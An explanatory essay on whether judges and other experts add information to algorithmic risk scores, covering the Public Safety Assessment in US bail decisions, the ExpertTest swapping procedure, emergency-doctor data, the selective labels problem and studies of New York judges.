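# Whether people add information to algorithmic risk scores: evidence from bail and sentencing

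## How a risk score enters a bail decision

In the United States, a judge or magistrate decides soon after an arrest whether the arrested person will wait for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which is a number or category computed from recorded facts such as age and past convictions. At this stage, the score estimates how likely the person is to miss court or be arrested again. The judge reads it along with the rest of the file and makes the final decision.

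The usual argument for letting a judge make the final decision is that she can add information. She may learn a fact that is relevant to the risk and isn't in the formula. But she may also react to the criminal record, which the formula has already counted, and then her review adds no new information. It is hard to determine empirically whether judges mostly do the first or the second.

Criminal legal systems are increasingly adopting risk scores (Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues, 2025, *Jurisdictional resource factors influencing adoption and implementation of the public safety assessment*). Dozens of US jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that uses only age and criminal history (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*). In a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026, *Man and Machine*) found only one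 working system that used advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board. The rest appear to rely on older, simpler statistical methods.

### The first decision after arrest

In an invented case that follows the real procedure, police in Davis County, Utah, arrest a 21-year-old man for possessing heroin. The arresting officer swears to a short written account of the circumstances, called a probable cause affidavit, and the jail books the man. Booking triggers an automatic PSA calculation, according to Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*, and the result is ready when a judge takes up the case, within 24 hours of the arrest.

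The judge then decides both whether the officer had adequate grounds for the arrest and what happens to the man in the meantime. Imai and colleagues, who ran a randomised trial of the PSA in Davis and three other Utah counties, report that the judge logs in to an online system, reads a file and enters a decision. There is no hearing, and the judge does not hear from the defendant, a defence lawyer or the prosecutor.

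Under the 2024 version of *Utah Code § 77-20-205*, which the legislature amended again in 2025, the magistrate had three choices. He or she could release the man on his own recognizance, which required only a promise to return and no payment, release him with conditions such as drug testing, a curfew, electronic monitoring or a payment of money, or order him detained. The order was temporary. A judge would make a new decision at the man's first court appearance, and the statute barred the judge from deferring to the earlier one.

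Under the same statute, the conditions had to reasonably ensure that the man would come to court, that victims, witnesses and the public would be safe, and that he would not obstruct the case. A magistrate could rely on a risk assessment among other sources, but could not base the decision solely on a score or, except in capital cases, solely on the seriousness of the charge.

Other places give judges a narrower task. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges may consider a fact only to the extent that it bears on pretrial misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or getting arrested for a new offence before the case ends. The city is unusually well suited to research because court records show whether the misconduct that judges had to prevent occurred. A Utah judge may impose a condition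 to protect a witness, but no PSA score measures that aim, and data on missed hearings and new arrests will not show whether she was right to impose it.

Whether a defendant given cash bail is released depends on whether he can pay. In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants typically pay a tenth of the bail as a deposit, so someone with bail of $5,000 needs $500 to get out. Imai and colleagues point out that even a defendant granted release on his own recognizance may stay in jail, because this arrest broke the terms of his release in another case or because immigration officers want him. Studies therefore count different things as "release". Imai and colleagues count decisions that require no cash bail, while Angelova and colleagues count people who got out, including those who paid. In another trial of the PSA, in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers compared decisions to impose cash bail with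 decisions to grant a "signature bond", the local name for own recognizance (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024).

### Nine facts, two scales and a flag

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a US philanthropy, developed the PSA in 2013. Its researchers assembled 1,515,051 past cases with 960 potential risk factors. They then narrowed the study to the 746,525 cases in which the defendant was released at some point before trial, according to Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*. Defendants who stayed in jail could not skip a hearing, so their cases could not show who would have skipped one if released. Researchers can observe misconduct only among people whom someone chose to release, which is known as the selective labels problem. It affects how scores are built and every later attempt to compare a score with a judge.

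The designers kept nine factors. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) states that race, ethnicity and geography are not among them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the weights seem to come from a logistic regression, a standard method that estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome; the designers then rounded the multipliers to whole numbers so that the points are easy to add up.

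Suppose the man in Davis County has another case already open, one misdemeanor conviction that brought no jail time, and one missed hearing last year. The table shows how he scores under the points in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national initiative that supports courts in using the tool. A dash means the fact does not count towards that outcome.

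| Recorded fact | His answer | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
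| Missed court in past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Points** | | 4 of 7 | 7 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| **Result** | | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | No flag |

(The row for a conviction of either kind combines the two above it. The violence column also gives an extra point to someone aged 20 or younger whose current offence is violent.)

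The open case counts in all three columns and supplies three of his seven points for a new arrest. Two more come from his age, and at 23 he would score 4 on that scale instead of 5. The heroin adds no points. If police had arrested him for a violent offence, two extra points in the last column would have raised the violence flag, but his two scaled scores would have stayed the same. The reason he missed the hearing hardly affects his score. Utah Courts' *A Guide to Manually Calculating a Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2018) tells staff to disregard a warrant that the court recalled because of a clerical error or because the defendant was in jail at the time, but a defendant who overslept gets the same points as one who fled the state.

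Scores like this predict moderately well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA. In that review, the area under the curve, the usual measure of accuracy, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that, given one defendant who went on to fail and one who did not, a tool rates the first as higher risk roughly 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

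### From score to recommendation

A local policy turns risk scores, which are estimates, into a recommended action, such as release, weekly check-ins or detention. The scoring is the same everywhere, but the recommendations are set locally. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes how local officials, including prosecutors and public defenders, together choose the recommendation for each combination of scores. Their choices reflect state law, local values and how much supervision the county can afford.

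Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* is a grid with one score along each side. It would place the man at Release Level 3, the strictest of three, with weekly check-ins. It gives people with his scores a 71% likelihood of appearing in court and a 74% likelihood of staying free of arrest, so he is more likely than not to succeed on each count. Another county could set looser conditions based on the same percentages.

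Local policy can also change a recommendation because of facts that don't affect the scores. A grid from the City of New Orleans moves anyone with a violence flag up one risk level. Utah's 2018 guide also listed offences that overrode its grid. If a defendant's scores alone would have led to a recommendation of release on own recognizance, but his charge was on the "Hold or Max Offense" list, the recommendation rose to the highest of five supervised levels.

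A judge who departs from a recommendation may therefore still agree with the score. She may accept that the man has a 74% chance of staying out of trouble but think the county's grid is too strict, or too lenient, for people at that level of risk. An override, meaning a human decision that departs from the recommendation, is weak evidence on its own that the judge sees the risk differently.

The PSA's sponsors have changed their minds about what the local policy should contain. The original version, the Decision Making Framework, could recommend detention or money bail. In 2018 Arnold Ventures, which now manages the foundation, replaced it with a Release Conditions Matrix that applies only after a judge has decided to release someone. In *Responsible Use of the PSA*, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research asks courts to remove detention, money bail and automatic increases for serious charges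 from their grids, arguing that such increases can undermine the tool's research basis. In its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, it rejects the word "recommendations" and prefers "presumptive" conditions, which are a starting point for the judge. The label makes little difference when comparing judges with a tool, because there is still a suggested action to depart from. But the trials in Utah and Dane County used the older framework, so their results are evidence about that version.

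The mid-Atlantic city used a different tool, which the jurisdiction built itself. Angelova and colleagues studied a version in use from 2016 to early 2020. Like the PSA, it reported two scores from 1 to 6, but it drew on more facts, including parole status and the type of charge. It recommended detention for any defendant who scored 6 for new arrest, whatever the other score, and release, with or without check-ins, for everyone else.

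### What else the judge sees

In that city the judge generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video from the jail and usually lasted less than five minutes. The report therefore contained nearly everything she knew about the case. It listed the scores, the recommendation and every factor behind them. It also gave a detailed description of the charges and the defendant's race, gender, residence and telephone number, if there was one. A pretrial services officer could add notes on aggravating factors, which happened in about 10% of cases. With a supervisor's approval, the officer could also advise the judge to override the algorithm. Officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always advising a harsher decision.

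Recorded facts are the inputs available to both the algorithm and the judge, such as age and prior convictions. Private information is anything the judge can use that the algorithm does not receive, even if it is not secret or useful. The charge description counts, although it is printed in the report for anyone who handles the case. So does a missing telephone number, whether or not people without telephones miss more hearings.

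The Utah judge had less information. She had the charges, the officer's affidavit, any online criminal records she chose to search and, in cases the trial assigned to receive it, the PSA. Imai and colleagues say the affidavit was usually a paragraph or two, but it could be shorter. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah judges want to know more about defendants before they set bail* (2017) gives an example that would fit the man in Davis County: "Suspect was in possession of heroin, field test positive." A judge who reads that has almost no private information to contribute. In Dane County there was a hearing, where the defence lawyer sometimes told the judge how long the defendant had lived in the county and whether he had a job or family nearby (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020).

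A PSA report gives judges more than a score. Before Utah adopted the PSA, according to Utah Courts, judges received no criminal history at this stage, and many looked up the standard bail amount for the charge. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to print the result for each of the nine factors next to the scores. A judge who decides differently after seeing the report may therefore be responding to the score or to a fact listed with it, such as another open case.

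### New information or the same facts again

Suppose the judge reads the man's scores, sees a recommendation to release him with check-ins, and sets high cash bail instead. Perhaps she read in the affidavit that he gave a false name and was carrying a bus ticket out of the state. The formula uses neither fact, and both could plausibly help predict whether he will return to court. Or perhaps she was alarmed by his open case. That case already adds four points across the two scales, so she is double counting if she raises her estimate of his risk because of it.

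Real files contain both private information and information the tool already counts. In the sample report that Angelova and colleagues reproduce, a homeless defendant was charged with endangering the welfare of children, and the algorithm recommended release with in-person reporting. The officer recommended a harsher option for three reasons: the defendant posed a threat to a victim, witness or the community; showed signs of mental illness; and was already on pretrial release for similar charges. The first two reasons are private information. The city's tool already counted pretrial release status, so only the similarity of the charges might be new in the third.

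A judge who overrides a recommendation may be using information the score lacks or reweighing information it already includes, and either can improve or worsen the decision. Simple point systems are rough, and Angelova and colleagues allow that a judge who gives parole status more weight than the formula does might be correcting it. They also cite evidence that private information can be worthless, from research in which judges' decisions shifted with the local football team's results. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases, and the court's record of an override doesn't show whether the judge had found something new or had given extra weight to an open case the score already counted.

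## When a human decision can add information to a score

Researchers can test whether judges use private information if they have a large set of decisions and know how each case turned out. Among defendants whose recorded facts are identical, they can check whether the ones a judge detained were riskier than the ones she released. If they were, she was probably using information outside those facts.

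The hope in giving judges the last word is that the judge and the algorithm together will decide better than either would alone, which is called complementarity. The judge doesn't have to be more accurate than the algorithm for this to happen. One judge could beat a crude point system just by weighing the criminal record more sensibly, and a better formula built from the same record could then match her. Another judge could be less accurate than the point system overall and still notice things that no formula is given. Replacing this second judge with a formula would lose that information, while a court might lose nothing by replacing the first with a better formula.

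### One private fact, used well and badly

Suppose that 1,000 defendants have the same score, that 20% of them would commit misconduct if released, and that a judge has to detain 200. The judge also knows something the score doesn't include, such as whether a relative has offered to bring the defendant to court. Of the 500 defendants with such an offer, 10% (50 people) would commit misconduct if released, compared with 30% (150 people) of the 500 without one.

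If she ignores the fact and detains 200 people at random, 20% of the 800 she releases will commit misconduct. If she detains 200 from the riskier half, she releases 500 people with a 10% risk and 300 with a 30% risk, and 140 of the 800, or 17.5%, commit misconduct. But she may misread the fact and detain 200 people from the safer half, perhaps because she thinks a family who turns up so quickly must have been through this many times before. She then releases 300 people with a 10% risk and 500 with a 30% risk, and 180 of the 800, or 22.5%, commit misconduct.

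The judge who misreads the fact does worse than random selection would. Her decisions are still informative because a researcher who noticed the pattern could treat each detention as a sign of low risk.

### The condition for adding nothing

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, put this idea in a form that researchers can test. Call the recorded facts X, the outcome Y and the human's decision D. The human adds no information if

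Y ⊥ D | X

which means that the outcome and the decision are independent once X is fixed. For bail, take all the defendants who share one particular set of recorded facts. The condition holds if the ones the judge detains would have committed misconduct at the same rate as the ones she releases, and if this is true for every set of facts.

In the invented example, the judge who picks at random meets the condition, because 20% of the people she detains would have committed misconduct, the same rate as among those she releases. The judge who uses the fact correctly violates it, because the rate is 30% among those she detains and 17.5% among those she releases. The judge who misreads the fact also violates it, with rates of 10% among those she detains and 22.5% among those she releases.

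A private fact can break the independence only if it is related to the outcome and also influences the decision. The local football team's results may influence a judge, but they are unrelated to whether the defendant comes to court. A defendant's bus ticket out of the state may predict that he won't appear, but it can't influence a judge who never hears about it.

By this standard, a judge adds no information by double counting a recorded fact, such as an open case. If X contains every recorded fact, two defendants with the same X either both have an open case or both don't, so counting open cases twice can't help her tell which of them is riskier.

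The answer may change if researchers match defendants only on their score. One defendant may have got his points from an open case and another from his age and a missed hearing. A judge who gives open cases more weight than the formula does could then separate them correctly without any private information. The PSA also ignores some differences in the facts it uses. It adds no points for age on the new-arrest scale once a defendant is 23, so a judge who treats a 24-year-old as riskier than a 60-year-old may well improve on the score using only their recorded ages. Matching on the score therefore tests whether the judge improves on that one formula, and researchers would have to match on all the recorded facts to test whether she improves on every formula that could be built from them.

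### An expert who predicts worse and still helps

Alur and colleagues use a simulated example to show why comparing the accuracy of a person and an algorithm can't settle whether the person adds information. The outcome is the sum of a recorded fact X between −2 and 2, a private fact U between −1 and 1, and random noise. The algorithm receives only X and predicts exactly X, which is the best possible prediction from X alone.

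The expert has both facts but counts each one only as +1 if it is positive or −1 if it is negative. Her predictions also vary at random from case to case.

The algorithm's average squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. Alur and colleagues also stretched and shifted the expert's predictions to fit the outcomes as closely as possible, in case they were only on the wrong scale. This reduced her error to 1.92, still well above the algorithm's, so anyone choosing between the two on accuracy would drop the expert.

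But her predictions depend partly on whether U is positive, and the algorithm has no access to U. Alur and colleagues don't combine the two predictions in this example, but we can do so by removing X's contribution of +1 or −1 from the expert's prediction and adding a quarter of what remains to the algorithm's prediction. The average squared error is then about 1.21, lower than that of either prediction alone.

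### The swapping test

Alur and colleagues designed a procedure called ExpertTest to find out whether real experts have such information. It pairs each case with another that has the same recorded facts, or the most similar ones available. For each pair, it flips a coin to decide whether to swap the two human decisions, and leaves the outcomes unchanged. It then counts the mistakes in the shuffled data, or applies another measure of loss, and repeats the shuffle many times.

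If the human adds nothing beyond the recorded facts, either decision was equally likely to go with either case, so the real decisions should produce about as many mistakes as the shuffled ones. If the real decisions nearly always produce fewer, chance is an unlikely explanation. The p-value is the share of shuffled data sets that do as well as or better than the real one, with ties broken at random.

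Most swaps change nothing. A swap matters only when the human treated the two cases differently and the two outcomes also differed. Pair up the 1,000 invented defendants at random, and in about 160 of the 500 pairs the judge will have detained one person and released the other. If she used the private fact correctly, about 40 swaps would add mistakes and 20 would remove them. If she picked at random, about 26 would do each. If she misread the fact, only 12 would add mistakes and 32 would remove them. The test looks only for decisions that beat the shuffled ones, so it wouldn't flag the judge who misread the fact, even though her decisions also break the independence condition. (Because of selective labels, nobody could make these counts from real bail data.)

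### Emergency doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues ran ExpertTest on data from 3,617 patients who came to three US hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. An emergency doctor had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. The standard tool for this decision is the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a point system like the PSA that uses nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and liver disease. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

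The researchers treated an admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital with bleeding within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had one of these adverse outcomes. The table compares the doctors with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome admitted | Other patients sent home |
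|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were cautious. A cut-off of 1 or 2 on the score would have sent many more people home but missed slightly more of those in danger. Alur and colleagues think that deciding by the score would arguably have been better than leaving the decision to the doctors.

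The doctors nevertheless passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. None of the 1,000 shuffled data sets had fewer mistakes than the real one. Only those 44 pairs provide evidence, because in the other 956 the doctors made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. With only 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1 and the p-value was 0.061, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

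The result doesn't depend on how anyone weighs a needless admission against a dangerous discharge, because each swap that changes the number of mistakes either adds one of each kind or removes one of each. This would be useful in bail, where people disagree about how many unnecessary detentions are worth one prevented crime.

The test can't identify what the doctors noticed. Alur and colleagues suggest blood thinners as one possibility, since these drugs make severe bleeding more likely, the score doesn't include them, and they may be missing from the patient's electronic record. The test also can't show which patients benefited from the doctor's judgement. In a follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Alur, Laine and colleagues sorted 2,893 of the same patients into 669 groups with identical inputs. This is enough data to detect added information on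 average, but most groups have only a handful of people, far too few to show for which patients the doctors added it.

The researchers found more evidence that doctors add information when they compared larger groups of patients. Among patients with the same score, the doctors' decisions still predicted adverse outcomes at most score levels, including those just above and below the recommended cut-off. The researchers also formed seven groups of patients that no simple decision tree could effectively separate, and the doctors' judgements added information to those models too. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) reports that algorithms often outperform people on average, but that human judgement can improve predictions in particular cases that researchers can identify in advance.

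### Where the test can mislead

Imperfect matching is the most obvious problem. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score groups measurements such as haemoglobin into bands, so a doctor who reads the exact figure could tell apart two patients in the same band without any private information. Alur and colleagues checked this by repeating the test with the raw measurements. No two patients then matched exactly, but among the 1,000 closest pairs, 36 swaps would have added mistakes and 6 would have removed them, so the banding doesn't seem to explain the result.

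However, when the researchers used as many pairs as possible, some of the paired patients were quite different, and the human may have treated them differently because of recorded facts. They simulated this problem with 500 cases and a human who used only recorded facts. When every case had to be paired, the test wrongly indicated in every run that the human had added information.

Small samples create the opposite risk. In another simulation, the recorded facts were useless, so an expert could beat a coin toss only by using private information. In four out of five runs with 1,200 cases, the test detected an expert who was right about 60% of the time. With 200 cases, an expert had to be right about 75% of the time to be detected as often. The test could therefore miss well-informed judges in a county that handles a few hundred bail cases a year.

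The test also assumes that the decision doesn't change the outcome. Bail decisions do change it, even when the judge doesn't order detention. If defendants whom the judge assigned to weekly check-ins come to court more often than others with the same recorded facts, she may have chosen the right people, or the check-ins may raise attendance for everyone.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied this difficulty in college advising. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, advisors received automatic warnings about struggling students and also met them in person. One student told an advisor that a medical condition kept him from walking far, so the advisor planned a schedule with classrooms close together, and the student went on to get high grades. Schechtman and colleagues credit the advisor's expertise in such a case only if the action helped,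 the advisor chose it because of something the algorithm lacked, and that same thing made the action more helpful.

They prove that data on recorded facts, actions and outcomes alone can never establish all of this. Advice that raised every student's grades would produce a link between advice and grades even if the advisors used no private information. The link can also be negative when advice helps, because students whom an advisor helps through family emergencies may benefit a lot and still have lower grades than other students. Schechtman and colleagues found that five of 20 kinds of intervention had a statistically significant link to later outcomes. They then searched the advisors' notes for evidence of what the advisors had known.

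The emergency study is less exposed to this problem, but not free of it. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, and that the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. But if the doctor sends home a patient who would have had a procedure in hospital, and the patient recovers without it, he counts as having had no adverse outcome. Being in hospital may therefore make a recorded adverse outcome more likely, which would make the doctors seem better at identifying high-risk patients than they were.

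Even sound evidence that people add information to a score doesn't guarantee that the two together will do better than either alone. Alur and colleagues describe added information as necessary for this complementarity, because combining two predictions can't improve on the better one if the other contains nothing new. It isn't sufficient, because someone still has to use the information well. The emergency doctors could tell apart patients whose records looked identical, but they also admitted many people who could have gone home. A hospital that let them overrule the score whenever they liked would get the unnecessary admissions along with the extra information.

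### How much the information is worth

ExpertTest can establish that some information is there, but its p-value doesn't measure how much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, supply a measure of size. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how often each outcome follows each piece of information, and who always makes the best choice given what she has. Let R(A) be her average payoff when she has only the algorithm's predictions, and R(A, H) her average payoff when she also has the human's decisions. The value that the human adds is

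R(A, H) − R(A)

Swapping A and H gives the value the algorithm adds to the human. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a similar check for private information: if the ideal decision-maker does better with the recorded facts and the human's decisions than with the facts alone, the human probably knew something those facts leave out.

To apply the measure to the 1,000 defendants, suppose the ideal decision-maker states each person's probability of misconduct and her payoff is 1 minus the squared error. With the score alone, she says 20% for everyone and averages 0.84. If she also learned the private fact, she would average 0.85, so the fact is worth 0.01. If she instead sees only the decisions of the judge who used the fact correctly, she says 30% for the people detained and 17.5% for the rest, and averages 0.8425. The decisions are therefore worth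 0.0025, a quarter as much as the fact, because the judge detained only 200 of the 500 riskier people and her decisions don't distinguish the other 300 from the 500 safer people.

The decisions of the judge who misread the fact are also worth exactly 0.0025, because the ideal decision-maker would work out that this judge detains safer people and would adjust its own estimates. A court that carried out the judges' orders would get 22.5% misconduct from this judge and 17.5% from the other. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier paper on this approach (2024), lists as a limitation that the method measures what an ideal decision-maker could gain.

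People often gain much less from an algorithm's predictions than they could. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors, which found that teams of humans and AI systems did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They also applied their own measure to 2022 data in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI model's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements contained about 30%. They would have done better by copying the predictions they were shown, so the problem lay in how they used them.

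The gain also depends on how much the human's information overlaps with the algorithm's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that an AI assistant should usually be judged by the joint value of its information and the human's, rather than by its value on its own. If most of the information in a score is already obvious to a judge, the score might help her less than a less accurate one would.

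Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 people who guessed house prices, first alone and then with a prediction from one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one was designed to add more information to people's guesses by using two extra features, which the researchers had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them. An ideal decision-maker who already had people's first guesses could have cut the average error by 4.61 percentage points with that model and 2 points with the other. Participants' actual errors fell by nearly the same amount with both, 6.24 points with the more informative model and 5.96 with the other. Both figures exceed the ideal gains because the ideal decision-maker starts by correcting the systematic errors in people's first guesses. The gap between the models widened when the screen also highlighted the features that gave the model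 information people had missed, with errors falling by 6.94 points for the more informative model and 5.31 for the other.

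## How far recorded facts explain judges' decisions

Researchers have also looked for signs that judges use private information in ordinary bail decisions, mostly without considering risk scores. They ask how closely judges' decisions follow the record, and whether judges do better or worse when they depart from it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish three influences on a judge's prediction: recorded facts, unrecorded facts about the case (such as remorse or a gang tattoo), and noise (such as the judge's tiredness or an irrelevant detail of the defendant's manner). Either unrecorded facts or noise could lead a judge to treat two defendants with identical records differently.

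### Outcomes that nobody can observe

The main obstacle is the problem of selective labels, which is that nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have come to court. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12 of the 60 (20%) miss court. If she picked the other 40 at random, about 8 of them would have missed court if released. If she detained them because they had told the police they were leaving the state, 20 of them might have. The data show only that between 12 and 52 of the 100 would have missed court if she had released everyone.

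An algorithm trained on the 60 released defendants would estimate everyone's risk at 20%. That is correct if the judge chose whom to release at random. If she was well informed, the true rate for all 100 is 32%, and a court that released them all based on the algorithm's estimate would get 32 missed hearings when it expected 20.

Researchers lack the outcome they need only when the algorithm would release someone the judge detained. If it would detain someone the judge released, they can look up what the defendant did. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues based a method on this difference in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The method requires several judges who differ in leniency but see similar defendants, which is roughly what happens when courts assign cases to whoever is on duty.

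Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss court. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 126 miss court. A researcher takes the lenient judge's 900 and removes the 200 whom the algorithm rates as riskiest. If 80 of those 200 missed court, then 100 of the remaining 700 did. The algorithm therefore matches the strict judge's release rate, but 100 defendants miss court instead of 126. The researcher doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 700.

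The method can't evaluate a rule more lenient than the most lenient judge. It also doesn't evaluate the algorithm working alone, since the lenient judge chose the first 100 people to detain, perhaps using private information. What it compares is how well the algorithm and the strict judge choose the additional people to detain. (Researchers later compared judges' overrides with an algorithm at each judge's own release rate, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.)

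### Whom New York judges released

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied these ideas to arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there had an even narrower task than those in the mid-Atlantic city: as Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) describe it, they decided on the basis of predictions of whether defendants would fail to appear in court. (A local agency already gave the judges a simple point-based recommendation, but the study is about the judges' decisions and not their response to it.)

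The researchers trained a machine-learning model on the cases of released defendants. The model combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before it. This method is much more flexible than the point systems that courts use, so the results don't show how the PSA would have performed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods as mixed, so we also can't assume that flexible methods always predict better.

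Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear and 62.7% were arrested again. The rates were this high even though they cover only the people judges chose to release, and so already include the benefit of anything the judges knew about who was safe to let go.

Kleinberg and colleagues also found that the additional people whom strict judges detained came from all parts of the risk ranking, including defendants whom the model rated as fairly safe.

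In simulations that replaced the judges' choices with the model's ranking, missed court dates fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the court could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. Later papers often repeat these figures as reductions in "crime", the original paper's shorthand for missed court dates. The simulated rule releases some people whom the judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved from released defendants with similar records. If the judges had good reasons for detaining them that the records don't show, the true gains would be smaller. The finding about the riskiest 1% doesn't have this weakness, because it rests on what released defendants did.

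### A model of the judge

A model could outperform the judges because it uses the criminal record better than they do, or because the judges weigh the record well on average but apply their own standards unevenly. To separate these explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues built a second model that predicts the judge's decision instead of the defendant's behaviour. It learns which recorded facts usually lead to detention, without using data on who missed court. The researchers then imagined a "predicted judge" who always follows this pattern.

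To see why the comparison is informative, suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with long records and 100 with short ones. She releases 20 of those with long records and 80 of those with short ones. The predicted judge, who follows her usual pattern in every case, also releases 100 people, all with short records. If everyone were released, 40 of those with long records and 10 of those with short ones would miss court.

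| Who decides | Missed court, long records | Missed court, short records | Total among 100 released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted judge | None released | 10 of 100 | 10 |
| Judge who departs at random | 8 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 16 |
| Judge with a little private information | 6 of 20 | 7 of 80 | 13 |
| Judge with a lot of private information | 1 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 5 |

Whether a judge does better than a model that predicts her decisions from the recorded facts depends on whether her departures from its predictions are well informed or mostly noise. In New York, the model did better than the real judges. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that "on net, the costs of inconsistency outweigh the gains from private information". They add that the departures might come from the judge's mood or from a feature of the case that she gives too much weight, such as the defendant's appearance.

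A judge can do worse than a model on net and still have useful information. The judge in the third row of the table does worse than her own model, with 13 missed hearings against 10. But within each group, the people she detained were riskier than the people she released. Among people with long records, 34 of the 80 she detained would have missed court (42.5%), compared with 6 of the 20 she released (30%). She would therefore meet Alur and colleagues' standard for adding information. She does worse than the model because she departs from her usual pattern too often for the amount she knows. The New York result is evidence that judges' departures made their predictions worse overall, but not that the judges noticed nothing useful. A judge who departed only when she had a strong reason might have beaten the model.

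Part of the predicted judge's success may also come from pooling many judges' opinions, which no single judge can do, however consistent she is. A model fitted to many judges' decisions averages out the differences between them as well as each judge's inconsistency from day to day.

### Mistakes or different aims

All these comparisons count missed court dates, but a judge may care about other things. She might think jail is too harsh for someone accused of stealing a sandwich, even if he is very likely to miss his hearing. If she released him and he missed it, the release would count against her in the data, although she had predicted his behaviour correctly.

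The economist Ashesh Rambachan tried to address this objection in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024). He assumes a judge may have any private information and may weigh a needless detention against a missed hearing however she likes. He then checks whether such a judge, with accurate beliefs about risk, could have made the decisions in the court's records.

The logic depends on a cut-off. A judge who predicts accurately and detains everyone above a certain risk will never release a group that is riskier, on average, than a group she detains. Suppose a strict judge releases some young defendants and 45% of them miss court. She also sees 100 older defendants and releases 60, of whom 6 miss court. The researcher needs to know how many of the 40 she detained would have missed court.

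A lenient judge released 95 of 100 similar older defendants, and 10 of them missed court. Even if all five she detained would have done the same, only 15 in 100 older defendants would miss court. So at most 9 of the strict judge's 40 older detainees, or 22.5%, would have missed court if released. The strict judge released young people at 45% risk and detained older people at 22.5% risk or less, and no single risk cut-off can produce that pattern.

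But this counts as a mistake only if she applies the same cut-off to both age groups. If she thinks jail does more damage to a 19-year-old than to a 50-year-old, she may deliberately accept more risk from the young, and her predictions could still be perfect. Rambachan therefore has to specify in advance which characteristics may affect a judge's aims and which can affect only her estimate of risk. If a judge may have a different cut-off for every combination of characteristics, almost any set of decisions is consistent with accurate predictions. The researcher also has to name the outcome the judge is trying to prevent, and the test will mislead if the judge had a different aim, such as protecting a witness.

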